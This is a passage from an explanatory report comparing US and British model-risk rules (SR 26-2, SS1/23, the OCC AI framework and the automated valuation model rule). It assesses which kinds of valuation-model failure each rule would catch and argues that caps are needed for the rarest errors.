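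SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such theories, so a program that only calculates loan interest isn't a model. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. The agencies add that an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

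A bank judges how much oversight a model needs partly by its inherent risk, which grows with complexity and poor data, and partly by its materiality. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on "model exposure", which a bank can measure by the total size of the portfolio. A bank could therefore rate a model immaterial because its portfolio is small, without ever checking the largest sum that depends on a single estimate.

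The part of the guidance most relevant to brittleness is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. The agencies list back-testing and outlier analysis as possible methods. An analyst studying outliers looks at the largest errors individually, and so could notice one badly priced houseboat that barely changed the average error. SR 26-2 lets banks choose the method. The agencies also describe ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model still performs as products, clients and markets change, and ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions.

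The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. The guidance is not binding, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that supervisors will not criticize banks for noncompliance alone. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

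SR 26-2 covers boosted trees but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, so a chatbot that reads company accounts is outside its scope. The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements but recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its answers vary or its supplier updates it.

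### The British principles and the valuation-model rule

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 covers banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA applies it to all models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology, so generative AI is not excluded.

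SS1/23 is more specific than SR 26-2 about the limits of a model's competence. Developers should vary the inputs to find the "operating boundaries" within which they expect acceptable performance. Firms should also check whether anyone has used a model beyond its intended purpose, and consider restricting or forbidding certain uses when they find serious faults. If a material model misses its targets by more than a tolerance the firm has set, the remedies include alternative models and closer review. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified that a firm doesn't have to meet these expectations to get permission to use an internal model. It has 12 months after getting permission to comply.

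The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for banks, warns that ordinary validation splits may miss a model's failure to generalise. The slides suggest preparing fallback models in advance and having a switch to turn a model off in extreme cases. They also say that checks every six months may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves.

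Unlike SR 26-2, the American rule on automated valuation models is binding. It took effect on 1 October 2025, according to *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If lenders or issuers of mortgage-backed securities use such a model to value a borrower's main home, they must have controls that aim for "a high level of confidence" in its estimates. The controls must also guard against data tampering and conflicts of interest, include random-sample tests, and follow anti-discrimination law.

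The rule covers decisions such as whether to grant or change a mortgage, but not the use of a model to monitor existing loans. The agencies set no maximum error or sample size and do not define "a high level of confidence".

### Principles or fixed tests

The agencies argue for principles because banks differ and technology changes, so a flexible rule can last longer and cost less to follow. The 2011 guidance also made detailed instructions unpopular. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, reports that many people found it too prescriptive and still unclear, and that examiners long treated it as if it were law. Banks also tend to prefer principles. When the Bank of England (2026) summarised three discussions with British financial firms, most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though regulated firms have an interest in giving that answer. But several thought that traditional validation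 would not be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread, and that more effort should go into testing and monitoring outcomes.

Outsiders can check the result of a fixed test and use it to compare banks. A bank that chooses its own measure can choose an average, which makes model A look better than model B. The Basel Committee also preferred a fixed count of breaches to pure judgement, though a model with twice the permitted breach rate passes nearly half the time. If the test uses a fixed list of homes, developers who know the list can also train a model to price those homes accurately but not others of the same kind.

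A shared test with fresh cases would avoid some of this. Several commenters on the valuation-model rule wanted a standards body and an independent organisation to test models. The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) records the agencies' reply that such bodies could be beneficial and that lenders are free to work with them. A larger, shared sample is more likely to include rare homes. A lender that checks 300 sales has about a 3% chance of including a type of home that makes up 1 in 10,000 sales. If 100 lenders that use the same model pooled their samples, they would have 30,000 sales and a 95% chance. They would still have to look at the largest errors one by one.

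### What each would catch

The table applies the three documents to failures described earlier and assumes that the institution follows them conscientiously.

| Failure | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | Valuation-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% errors on 1% of homes | Yes, if the bank studies outliers | Yes, if the bank splits its results by type of home | Probably, if reviewers look beyond the average; 300 random sales would include about three |
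| Errors on a kind of home that makes up 1 in 10,000 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely; about a 3% chance with 300 sales |
| A mansion beyond the range of the training data | Possibly, as a use beyond the model's purpose | Likely, through operating boundaries | Only by chance |
| Many loans going wrong in the same crisis | Possibly, through combined model risk | More likely, through tests on different economic conditions | Unlikely |
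| A chatbot that reads the wrong company's accounts | Outside its scope | Probably within its scope | Outside its scope |
| An instant buyer that overpays | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

SS1/23 is the best of the three in principle because it asks firms to look for the conditions under which a model stops working. None of the three would reliably reveal the rarest failures, so a lender depends on limits such as caps for those, which work even if nobody has found the fault.

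Several of the worst cases in the earlier sections happened where none of these documents applies. Zillow Offers bought homes with its own and borrowed money, so its valuations were neither a bank's models nor the basis of a borrower's mortgage. Cook County homeowners whose assessments are too high deal with a county office. Their remedy is to appeal, but they have to notice the error first.
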